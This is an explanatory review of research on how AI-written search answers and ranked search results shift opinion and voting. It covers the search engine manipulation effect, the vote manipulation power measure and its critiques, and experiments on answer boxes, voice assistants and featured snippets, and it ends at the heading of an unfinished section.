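# Measuring how AI-written search answers influence opinion, compared with ranked search results

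## From a ranked list of pages to one written answer

For most of the web's history, search engines answered a query with a ranked list of links, and users chose which pages to open. Many search engines now write their own answer and place it above the list or in place of it. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, a summary shown on some results pages. It began in May 2023 as an opt-in experiment, and Google launched it to the US public a year later. Chatbots such as ChatGPT do something similar when they search the web before replying. The term "answer engine" covers both kinds of system, since each retrieves pages and writes one answer from them.

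People ask AI search systems about candidates, ballot measures and disputed policies, so it matters whether the answers change what people think and how they vote. Researchers had the same concern earlier about ranked lists, and coined the term search engine manipulation effect for the shift in opinion or voting preference caused by ranking results to favour one side. Their methods assume a list, though, and much of what they recorded has no counterpart in a written answer.

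### How the two kinds of page come about

Google explains in its guide for website owners that it produces a results page in three stages. First, programs called crawlers download pages from the web. Google then analyses the text and images on those pages and stores the results in an index, a very large database. When someone types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and orders them by relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device. A search for bicycle repair shops therefore brings up different pages in Paris and in Hong Kong. The query also affects the layout. A search for bicycle repair shops will probably produce local results, while a search for "modern bicycle" is more likely to produce pictures.

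The steps in search that matter for studying opinion are retrieving, ranking and displaying pages. The search engine decides which pages appear and in what order, but other people wrote them. This holds even for the featured snippet, a short extract that Google selects from one page and shows in a box above the list.

An answer engine also retrieves pages, but it then selects passages from them, writes new text and cites sources for it. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how this works at Google, based on the company's documentation. The system issues several related searches on subtopics of the query, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For example, a question about whether rent control works might trigger separate searches on rents, construction and how often tenants move. A language model then writes one summary from the returned material. During the writing, Google's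 models search for more supporting pages, so the links beside an overview can include pages that don't appear in the ten results below it.

The two formats may also draw on different pools of pages. Any page that Google has indexed and can show with a snippet is eligible for an overview, but since the summer of 2026 a setting has let site owners withdraw a whole site from Google's AI search features. According to Rijo, Google shows an overview only where its systems determine that a summary adds something to the ordinary results, so the share of queries that get one (the activation rate) is also worth measuring. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that, in searches about the Iran war, Google in the UK withheld overviews for queries about the latest events but showed them for queries about the background.

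### What changes for someone measuring influence

A researcher studying a ranked list can record each page's position, score each page for the side it favours, and give the top positions more weight because people click them more. A written answer has no such ranking. Its sentences come in order and it has links, but a link's position beside a paragraph is weak evidence of how much of the paragraph came from that page.

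A written answer also merges its sources. Soon after the 2024 launch, an AI Overview suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza, advice that people traced to an old forum post. In a ranked list, the post would have appeared under the forum's name, and most readers would have known how far to trust it. The overview presented it in the same voice as everything else. A political answer can likewise combine a newspaper report and an advocacy group's talking point in one sentence that neither published. Checking the citations doesn't fully solve this problem. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit by a US organisation concerned with elections, cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's overviews often pointed to sources that didn't support the statements beside them.

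The lean of an answer, meaning the direction and degree in which it favours one side relative to a stated baseline, then has to come from its wording and from what it leaves out. Omission is harder to catch because an answer can leave out a great deal without containing an error. In January and February 2026, States United collected 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google to questions that voters in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania might ask. Its coders found no factual errors, so a fact-check would have passed every response. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time, and Google's written summaries did so 44.4% of the time. Much of this came from Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and more were still filing, so it looks like a failure to keep up rather than favouritism, though a reader would still not see the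 missing candidates.

Written answers also vary. Ranked lists do too, as the bicycle shops show, but a language model picks its words partly by chance, so two people who type the same question at the same moment can get different text. The product also changes, sometimes so much that answers collected on one day are a poor guide to the next day's. Between 28 and 30 January, Google's responses to States United in a private browsing window averaged about 225 words. From 2 February, many of them shrank to a nine-word line above a list of links. Summaries returned on 10 to 12 February and again on 19 February, then links replaced them again. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6 as the summaries disappeared.

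Finally, people may read only the written answer and never open a page. With a ranked list, most of the persuading happens on the websites people click through to. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries. Among those who had seen AI answers in search, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. People may well overstate how often they click, as the report acknowledges.

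In the Reuters Institute's 2026 data, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from a chatbot, against 19% from a search engine. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of the sample used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often click through, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). These users are a keen minority, and their habits may not carry over to someone who glances at an AI overview on the way to something else.

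### Influence as a comparison

It is tempting to say that an answer influenced a reader if the reader's opinion changed after reading it. But opinions drift for other reasons. People see the news, think again, or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Influence is better defined as the difference between what a person believes after seeing the answer and what that same person would have believed after seeing something else. In symbols, for reader *i*:

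influence on *i* = *Y*ᵢ(answer) − *Y*ᵢ(alternative)

where *Y*ᵢ is the reader's opinion on some scale. Nobody can observe both terms, since a person who has read the answer can't also be a person who hasn't. What researchers can do is compare the averages of two similar groups.

The definition makes the alternative part of the result. Suppose that voters rate a ballot measure from 0 to 100. Those who read a written answer average 56, those who read a ranked list on the same question average 52, and those who read nothing average 50. The answer's influence is 6 points compared with nothing and 4 points compared with the list. Both numbers are correct, and a report that gives one of them without naming the comparison has told its readers very little. (Neither alternative is neutral merely because it is familiar; the list may have a lean of its own.)

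Four terms come up in almost every study of this kind:

- In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in what they see. For example, a computer's coin toss sends each of 1,000 voters either to the written answer or to the ranked list.
- The control group is the group that receives the alternative. In that experiment it is the voters who see the list.
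- A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages. If support for a candidate goes from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, which is also a rise of 10 percent. Some well-known figures on search ranking are of the second sort, and they sound larger.
- Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the averages are 56 and 52 and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = 4/20 = 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. It lets them compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale.

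### Lean, effect and reach

Claims about AI and elections often fail to distinguish which way an answer leans, how much it changes a reader's opinion, and how many people see it. One voter's story shows how much these differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a woman who consulted Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races in detail and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over city council member Nithya Raman.

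The advice clearly leaned one way, but the baseline matters because she had stated a goal, and tactical advice on how to reach it differs from an endorsement. She was torn, so the advice may have swayed her, but she may also have settled on Bass after an evening with the voter guides. Nor does the story show how many other voters asked the same thing or whether they got the same reply. Finding out requires an audit, which queries the system from outside with controlled inputs and analyses its answers, along with an experiment on readers and data on use.

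A study that does one of these jobs well often gets credit for all three. States United examined content and has no data on whether anyone's vote changed. Polls on chatbot use don't record what the chatbots wrote. Even a strongly slanted answer has no effect on an election unless people read it and it influences them.

### How many people see these answers

The most recent data are on how many people see AI summaries, and nearly all of them come from surveys. In August 2025, 65% of US adults said they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, including 45% who see them often or extremely often, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Among adults under 30, 62% said they see them at least often, compared with 23% of those 65 and over.

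Six months later, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked instead whether people ever read such summaries. Sixty percent said yes, 30% said no and 10% weren't sure. The earlier 65% was the share who came across summaries, so the two figures don't show a decline. Among adults under 30, 72% said they read them (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*).

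People do not always report accurately whether they have seen an AI search answer. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 54% of respondents across six countries said they had seen one in the past week. In France the figure was 29%, even though Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews there. Some of those respondents will have used other search engines, and others may have mistaken a featured snippet for an AI answer.

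Deliberate use of chatbots for politics is much rarer, and the figure depends heavily on the question:

- Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, just before the midterms. Eight percent said that they were using chatbots for information about the elections.
- In May 2026, 15% of registered voters thought themselves very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, in a poll described by the newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* The pollsters recruited through digital advertisements and text messages, so the sample is weaker than Pew's random one, and an intention is easier to report than an action.
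- Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll from April, found that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally.
- In Britain, one in five adults had used an AI chatbot or an AI search service to find information about elections in 2026, by the account of the newsletter anchorchange. The question took in AI search as well as chatbots, which probably explains much of the distance from Pew's 8%.

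Pew's October figure is the most useful of these for estimating influence on a U.S. election because it covers current behaviour close to the vote. According to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of the 427 respondents who used chatbots for this purpose looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had seen elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Forty percent of 8% is about 3% of adults, which is a rough estimate because the margin of error for the smaller group is 5.7 percentage points.

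More people still use search than chatbots for political information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults in July and August where they go first to check whether news about the midterms is true; 37% chose an internet search and 4% chose a chatbot. In the poll that caucusai describes, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. Many of them will have seen an AI Overview without looking for one, but these polls don't show how many because they don't record which political searches produced an overview.

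Many people somewhat trust AI-written answers, but few trust them strongly. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search had at least some trust in them, and only 6% had a lot. AP-NORC found that 9% of respondents were extremely or very confident that information from AI chatbots or search results is reliable, while 49% were not very or not at all confident. These figures don't measure influence, because a person can doubt AI summaries in general and still form a new belief about a candidate after reading one, especially if they knew nothing about the candidate beforehand.

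## What experiments on the order of search results found

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson introduced the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) in a 2015 paper, which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. Both were then at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a non-profit in California. Later studies on election searches have largely copied the design of these experiments. Epstein's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *America's Digital Shield* (2023), reprints the paper in full.

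### The 2015 experiments

Participants read a short biography of each candidate, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use Kadoodle, a mock search engine that looked like Google but showed only results the researchers had chosen. It listed 30 real results, six to a page, each linking to a copy of the web page. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

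Three independent human raters scored how strongly each web page favoured one candidate or the other, and the researchers ordered the results by those scores. One group saw the pages most favourable to candidate A at the top and those most favourable to candidate B at the bottom. Another group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Everyone could open all 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the order of the results. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, and the assistants running the sessions didn't know the assignments.

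The first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. They used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott because Americans were unlikely to have opinions about it. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on a 10-point scale. In the first experiment, the number of people choosing the candidate favoured by their search results rose by 48.4%, but a quarter of those who saw biased results appeared to notice the bias.

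The researchers then tried to mask the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page. With that result in fourth place, 15% of people noticed the bias and the rise was 63.3%. With it in third place, nobody noticed and the rise was 36.7%. Only 68 people saw a biased list in each of these experiments, and the margins of error overlap, so we can't tell from the three figures whether masking strengthens or weakens the effect. The experiments do suggest that five of the six results on a first page can favour one candidate without readers remarking on it. To avoid planting the idea of bias, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, and they accept that this probably missed some who had noticed.

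The fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 US states, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The rise was 37.1%, or between 33.5% and 36.7% after weighting the sample to resemble the US population. Surprisingly, the 120 people who noticed the lean seemed to move further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't (45.0% against 36.3%). However, the margin of error for such a small group covers both figures, and people who notice a lean may be the ones who read most carefully.

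The fifth experiment is the most realistic. During India's 2014 national election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided English-speaking voters who had not yet voted. They showed them lists favouring Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, with no neutral group. These participants knew the candidates well, with average familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. The rise was 10.6%, less than a third of the figure from the US online experiment. Partway through, the researchers hired a local consultant to improve the rankings. The rise was 9.5% before the changes and 12.3% after them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

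### What vote manipulation power measures

All of these percentages are values of vote manipulation power (VMP), which Epstein and Robertson defined as

VMP = (*x*′ − *x*) / *x*

where *x* is the number of people in the leaning groups who choose the favoured candidate before the search, and *x*′ is the number who do so afterwards. The calculation pools the groups. Someone who saw the pro-Gillard list counts if they chose Gillard, and someone who saw the pro-Abbott list counts if they chose Abbott.

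Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on topics other than elections, including whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. For the AI question, they showed 246 people a list of search results that favoured one view or the other. The number who chose the view their list favoured rose from 124 before the search to 155 afterwards. This net gain of 31 people is 25.0% of the original 124, but as a share of the whole group, support for the favoured view rose by 12.6 percentage points, from 50.4% to 63.0%.

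The two measures are related in a simple way:

rise in percentage points = VMP × share who chose the favoured side beforehand

When there are two options and people are randomly assigned to lists, the starting share is usually close to half, so the rise in percentage points is about half the VMP. With three candidates, the rise is about a third of the VMP. The same rise gives a larger VMP when the starting share is smaller. An increase from 10% to 20% is a VMP of 100%, while an increase from 50% to 60% is a VMP of 20%.

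The published counts allow this conversion for eight experiments, five from Epstein and Robertson and three from Epstein and Li:

| Topic | People shown a leaning list | Chose the favoured side before | Chose it after | VMP | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian election, San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| Australian election, San Diego, mask in fourth place | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
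| Australian election, San Diego, mask in third place | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| Australian election, US online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| Indian election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Whether people are born gay | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

### Zweig's critique

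Katharina Zweig made the best-known criticism of VMP in *Watching the watchers*, a 2017 article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Zweig accepts that the order of results influenced people but argues that VMP greatly exaggerates the size of the effect.

One objection is that VMP adds together the gains of every candidate, although anyone rigging a search engine would favour only one. In the US online experiment, Gillard gained 172 votes in the group of 700 shown the pro-Gillard list (24.6%), and Abbott gained 88 in the group of 700 shown the pro-Abbott list (12.6%). The VMP of 37.1% is almost exactly the sum of those two shares. It is still sound as a percentage increase, since it lies between the 54% rise in Gillard's vote and the 23% rise in Abbott's. But later in their paper, Epstein and Robertson wrongly describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters whom SEME can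 sway. It can't be a proportion, because it has no upper limit. Zweig constructs an example with three candidates in which it comes to 110%.

Zweig also points out that VMP leaves out the control group. In the US online experiment, 44 of the 700 people who saw the balanced list moved to Gillard, so part of Gillard's gain in the pro-Gillard group would probably have happened anyway. This is a fair objection to claims about a single candidate, but the average is 18.6 points with or without a correction for this drift of 6.3 points. Subtracting the drift from Gillard's gain leaves 18.3 points, and adding it to Abbott's gain, which the drift reduced, gives 18.9. The Indian experiment had no control group, so the same check isn't possible there.

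Zweig estimates that in India, a list of search results favoring one candidate shifted 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. This agrees with the 3.6 points in the table. Zweig still considers an effect of this size important in close elections.

### Where "20%" and "80%" come from

The abstract of the 2015 paper says that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences "by 20% or more". In a two-way race, a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 20% raises the favored candidate's support by about 10 percentage points, though many readers will take the abstract to mean that one voter in five changes sides.

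The VMP in the Indian experiment came close to 20% only after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people they called oppositional, which raised it from 10.6% to 19.8%. Zweig explains that these people had chosen the favoured candidate before the search and abandoned that candidate afterwards. The counts are consistent with this, since removing 56 of the 728 original supporters leaves 672, and a rise from 672 to 805 is 19.8%. The higher figure therefore counts the 133 people who moved towards the favoured candidate but leaves out the 56 who moved away. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could identify such people in advance and not show them the biased ranking. That may be possible, but the researchers identified them from their responses to the search, which a company would not have in advance.

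The 80% figure is now applied to voters in general. Epstein and Li write that SEME can shift undecided voters by as much as 80% in some demographic groups. Zweig traces the number to India, but it comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment. Its published margin of error runs from 62.5% to 97.5%. The formula that reproduces the paper's other margins gives that range for a rise from 20 people to 36. The highest figure from India, 72.7% among unemployed men in Kerala, fits a rise from 11 people to 19. Zweig objects that researchers who divide a sample into enough small groups will find an extreme result in one of them by luck, and that objection therefore holds whichever country the 80% came from.

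Among these studies, Epstein's group replies only briefly, in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025), which notes that Zweig's article had not been peer reviewed and says that the group's own figures may be too low because people in real life see biased results many times. Neither point addresses the arithmetic. The group's own data offer a better defence, since participants also placed themselves on an 11-point scale between the two sides. In Epstein and Li's experiments, the average moved towards the favoured view by 0.96 points on artificial intelligence, 1.21 on fracking and 0.93 on sexual orientation. Dividing by the standard deviations gives Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These values compare the same people before and after, so they aren't quite equivalent to a comparison between two groups. The effects are small to moderate, and they don't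 depend on whether VMP is a good measure.

### Replications and bias alerts

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the US online experiment with material from the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. The VMP was 39.0%, compared with 37.1% in the original. Two of the four researchers, David Lazer and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, had not worked on the 2015 paper. Robertson had also moved to Northeastern by then.

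The same study, with 3,600 people in 39 countries overall, tested whether a warning would reduce the effect. Some participants saw a banner above the results telling them which candidate the ranking favoured, which cut the VMP to 22.1%. Others also saw a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured, and the VMP fell to 13.8%. If about half the participants favoured each candidate at the start, support for the candidate favoured by the ranking rose by roughly 20 percentage points without a warning, 11 with the banner and 7 with both the banner and labels.

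People who saw the warnings also clicked more on lower results and spent longer on those pages. Their opinions may have shifted less because they distrusted the top results, because they read more of the other side, or both. People who noticed the bias in the results without a warning shifted further than those who didn't notice it, as in 2015.

Epstein and colleagues reported that only alternating the results removed the effect entirely. This is unsurprising, because an alternating list favours no candidate. People's opinions can still shift after they see a balanced list, as happened with the 44 people who moved towards Gillard in 2015.

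Epstein and Li's three experiments on topics other than elections had 1,137 participants and produced the VMPs of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% in the table. The smallest was for sexual orientation, where participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 3.1 for artificial intelligence. The lists had no mask, and between 29% and 50% of the people shown a list that favored one side noticed that it did.

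### Repeated searches

A single session can't show much about how search results affect someone who searches for months before an election, so in the 2025 study Epstein and colleagues had some people search three times in a row. Some of the pages were new each time, but the results leaned the same way throughout. The participants were Americans who said in May 2016 that they hadn't decided how to vote, and the candidates were Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The vote manipulation power (VMP) was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. In a separate group that searched only once, it was 11.5%.

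Epstein and colleagues describe the effect of repeated searches as additive, but the gains shrank quickly. The percentages fit a rise from 84 supporters among 176 people to 96 after one search, 101 after two and 103 after three. Average movement on the 11-point scale followed the same pattern, reaching 0.40, 0.58 and 0.60 points.

The gains also shrank with each added round in the study's other two experiments, which used Australian candidates whom the American participants didn't know. With tweets, the VMP was 49.7% after one round, 61.8% after two and 69.1% after three. With the voice assistant, it was 72.1%, 91.2% and 98.6%, though by the third round it had little room left to rise. None of the three experiments tested whether a search a week later would shift opinion more than a third search on the same day. Participants answered the final questions right after the last round, so it is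 unknown how long any of these shifts last.

### How far the results generalise

The studies that use VMP all come from Epstein's institute and its collaborators, and they share a mock search engine, a procedure and a measure. Their agreement is good evidence that the procedure gives stable results, but weaker evidence that the same thing happens on Google. Researchers elsewhere, using different methods, have found that rankings can affect opinions on vaccination and medical treatment. The data are also old. Epstein and Li published in 2024, but they recruited their participants in March 2016, and the Clinton and Trump searches date from May 2016. The mock engine showed no answer boxes or AI summaries.

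A more important limit on applying the numbers is that the researchers chose people without firm views. Using the Australian election gave them participants with no stake in the outcome. Epstein and Li turned away anyone with strong beliefs about the topic, and the 2025 study turned away anyone who had already decided between Clinton and Trump. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, since people who have made up their minds are presumably harder to sway, but the results describe persuadable people rather than the public.

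Even among undecided people, those who know more about the candidates seem to be harder to sway. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 38.7% for participants who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew them well. In studies where participants already knew the candidates, the VMP was 10.6% in India and between 11.5% and 14.3% after one search on Clinton and Trump.

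### Order or exposure

Epstein argues that the order of results changes people's opinions because they have learned to trust the top result. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is nearly always at the top, so people come to believe that higher results are truer and apply that belief to questions about candidates. In support of this, Epstein describes an experiment in which the answers to factual questions appeared at random positions in the list. Politically slanted results then influenced the participants less.

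A simpler possible explanation is that participants moved towards the favoured candidate because nearly everything they read was on that candidate's side, regardless of how much they trusted the ranking. People start at the top of a list and soon stop reading. In an unmasked list from the 2015 experiments, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate, and participants spent most of their time on that page. Although everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, different groups mostly read different ones.

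Search results may influence opinion through an order effect, in which a reader gives more weight to a page because it ranks higher, or an exposure effect, in which a reader adopts the view that most of the pages they read support. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these effects in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Their 364 participants held mild views on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist. Each participant saw a single page of ten results, five on each side, for at least two minutes. The order was close to balanced, moderately one-sided, or extreme, meaning that all five results for one side ranked above all five for the other.

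Seventy percent of participants changed their position after reading. The average change, including participants who didn't change position, was about one point on a seven-point scale, and it didn't differ significantly between the three orders. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 8.6 times more likely if order made no difference than if it did. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects are an unlikely explanation for the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

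That is the main evidence against an order effect, but the test measured how far people moved and ignored the direction. People who moved one point towards the favoured side scored 1, as did people who moved one point away from it, so a list could have shifted opinion towards the side it favoured without changing the average. The researchers had planned to include direction but dropped it because half the lists favoured each side and the movements would have cancelled out. They could have avoided the cancelling by measuring movement towards whichever side each list favoured, as Epstein does.

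Average movement towards the favoured side, calculated from the figures Draws and colleagues published, was about 0.01 points with the nearly balanced order, 0.09 with the moderate one and 0.34 with the extreme one. In the extreme condition, people who saw supporting pages first became more supportive by 0.50 points, while those who saw opposing pages first became less supportive by 0.17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01), but Draws and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating. A movement of 0.34 points is a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.24, a little below the values from Epstein and Li's experiments. The two research teams therefore disagree more about why a one-sided ranking moves people than about whether it does. Epstein and colleagues list this study among the full or partial replications of SEME, which is a generous description because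 its planned test found no effect.

The evidence suggests that the order of results influences opinion by changing which pages people read. In the extreme condition, 74% of the pages people opened were supportive when supportive pages came first, compared with 32% when opposing pages did. Across the whole study, people who opened a higher share of supportive pages became more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the order made no detectable difference, which is hard to explain if readers trust a page more for being at the top.

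These findings are inconclusive. Those 77 people were spread across all three orders, so many saw only a slight lean. Participants chose which pages to open, and whatever led them to the supporting pages may also have changed their opinions. However, Draws and colleagues found no sign that people's earlier views influenced what they clicked. A stronger test would randomly assign people to read particular pages in a particular order.

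The distinction matters for AI-written answers because they don't present readers with ranked pages. If SEME depends on trust in high positions, we can infer little about written answers from experiments on ranked lists, unless readers treat the whole answer as a kind of top result. If it depends on the balance of what people read, the concern applies directly to written answers. Readers can choose which pages to open even from a very one-sided list, and about a quarter of the pages people opened in the most supportive condition argued the other way. An answer drawn only from the top five results of that list would have used no opposing pages. The system determines the mix of views in a written answer, and everyone who reads only the answer gets the same mix.

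On this account, a written answer that favors one side could influence opinion more than a list of results that does, but it also gives people much less to read. Participants in the 2015 experiments spent an average of 4.5 to 10.5 minutes searching, whereas an AI Overview takes about a minute to read. The figures from the ranking studies therefore can't be used as estimates of a written answer's effect.

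The two explanations also require different measurements. If only exposure matters, researchers should score how much of an answer supports each side. If order matters too, they also need to record which side comes first, and they can test its effect by giving two groups the same paragraphs in opposite orders. Warnings may also work differently for written answers. The 2017 alerts led people to pages further down the list, but someone warned about a written answer has to open its sources or search again to find the other side.

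## What experiments on single answers found

Experiments on ranked lists can't show whether a written answer would move people more or less than a list that favours the same side. That difference, with content and lean held equal, is the format effect. Most experiments on single answers don't isolate it either. Many compare a one-sided answer with a balanced list, so the two groups of readers see a different lean as well as a different format. In terms of average opinion after reading:

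leaning answer − balanced list = (leaning answer − leaning list) + (leaning list − balanced list)

Experiments that compare a leaning written answer with a balanced list measure the combined effect of format and lean. The format effect is what remains after subtracting the effect of a list with the same lean. Suppose an answer favouring a ballot measure raises support by 6 points compared with a balanced list. If a list with the same lean would also have raised support by 6 points, the format made no difference. If that list would have raised it by 9, the written answer was less persuasive than the list.

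### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Featured snippets and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa gave single answers long before search engines wrote AI summaries. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) called the influence of such answers on opinions and behaviour the "answer bot effect". Their paper, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, reports three experiments that tested it with 1,736 American voters. They followed the same procedure as the ranking experiments, again using Australian candidates the participants hardly knew.

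In one experiment, 421 people searched a list that favoured either Julia Gillard or Tony Abbott, and about half of them also saw a box above the list favouring the same candidate. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). On an 11-point scale between the two candidates, people moved about as far without the box (1.96 points) as with it (1.89). The box led people to open fewer results, 3.35 on average compared with 4.25.

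The one-sided list may have left the box little to add. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment with 177 people, in which the list alternated between pages favouring each candidate. A one-sided box above this balanced list produced a VMP of 38.6%. But participants' impressions of the candidates, and their ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness, didn't shift significantly towards the candidate the box favoured.

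The wording of the boxes may explain this odd combination. One box read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and the other made the same claim about Abbott. People who have to choose between two candidates they don't know may follow a recommendation like that, or assume the researchers want them to, without forming much of an opinion about either. The experiment is reasonable evidence about endorsements at the top of a results page, but weaker evidence about answers that favor a candidate through their choice of facts.

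In the voice experiment, 1,138 participants picked questions from a list of ten, and a simulated Alexa called Dyslexa answered aloud, contrasting the candidates' policies. Some heard that Scott Morrison wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while Bill Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China. Others heard the same answer with the names swapped. The experiment assigned policies to the candidates regardless of their real positions, which is a cruder kind of bias than a slanted account of those positions. Two groups also heard one answer favouring the other candidate, to mask the bias.

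| What people saw or heard | People shown a lean | VMP | Movement on the 11-point scale | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided list, no box | 208 | 44.1% | 1.96 | 0.56 |
| One-sided list, one-sided box | 213 | 48.7% | 1.89 | 0.55 |
| Balanced list, one-sided box | 119 | 38.6% | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| One voice answer | 142 | 43.8% | 1.09 | 0.42 |
| Four voice answers | 153 | 59.5% | 2.42 | 0.93 |
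| Four voice answers, one of them a mask | 156 | 59.2% | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Six voice answers | 145 | 65.8% | 2.46 | 1.04 |
| Six voice answers, one of them a mask | 154 | 50.0% | 2.06 | 0.79 |

VMP makes the conditions look more alike than the 11-point scale does. A box above a balanced list had nearly as much effect as a one-sided list when measured by VMP, but it moved people less than half as far on the scale. VMP measures only whether people switch candidates, and people who know nothing about either candidate may need only a small push to switch. Results on the scale also suggest that the influence of repeated answers levels off, since six answers moved people barely further than four.

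Only 4.9% of people who heard one answer noticed the lean, compared with 40.7% of those who heard six unmasked answers. In experiments with ranked lists, people who noticed a lean had moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. When a box appeared above a balanced list, people who noticed the lean moved less than everyone else, with a VMP of 12.5% compared with 44.4%. Epstein and colleagues conclude that noticing bias in a single answer makes people trust it less. The group that heard four unmasked answers supports this, since people who noticed the lean had a lower VMP than those who didn't (21.7% against 75.0%), but there was almost no difference in the group that heard six (63.3% against 67.4%). Only 23 people noticed the lean in the box experiment, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to design warnings.

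None of the three experiments randomly assigned some people to an answer and others to a list with the same lean. The table's results for the one-sided list and the one-sided box come from separate experiments, and people who saw the box had a balanced list underneath it, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Featured snippets on debated questions

*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) used real extracts from web pages, which are closer to what a search engine shows. The study gave each of 182 people one of three questions with reasonable arguments on both sides: whether obesity is a disease, whether intellectual property rights should exist or whether students should have to wear uniforms. None of them had a strong view on their assigned question. Everyone saw a featured snippet above nine ordinary results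 that alternated between the two sides.

People who saw a supportive snippet became more supportive by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, and those who saw an opposing one became less supportive by 0.28. The gap between the two groups gives a Cohen's *d* of 0.70, but because the groups were pushed in opposite directions, half the gap, about 0.4 points, is a better estimate of the effect of one snippet. That is close to the 0.34 points calculated earlier for the most one-sided ranking tested by Draws and colleagues, even though the snippet here appeared at the top of a balanced page.

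Bink and colleagues also controlled the material unusually well. They prepared four snippets for each question and showed all four in the top four places on every version of the page, changing only their order and which one appeared in the box. The experiment therefore shows that it matters which snippet a search engine promotes, but not whether the box or the top position caused the effect. Separating the two would have required a group that saw the same snippet as an ordinary first result, without the box.

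Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and about half of all clicks went to the snippet's source page. Most people therefore formed their view from the results page alone. Some also adopted the snippet's reasoning. Among 99 people who hadn't already used the snippet's type of argument (moral or economic, for example), 32% used it afterwards. Bink and colleagues compared this with the 14% they would expect if people chose at random among seven types. That benchmark is probably too low, because people could give several arguments and some types come up more naturally on a given question. A fairer benchmark would be how often people who saw a different snippet used the same type of argument.

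### AI summaries above search results

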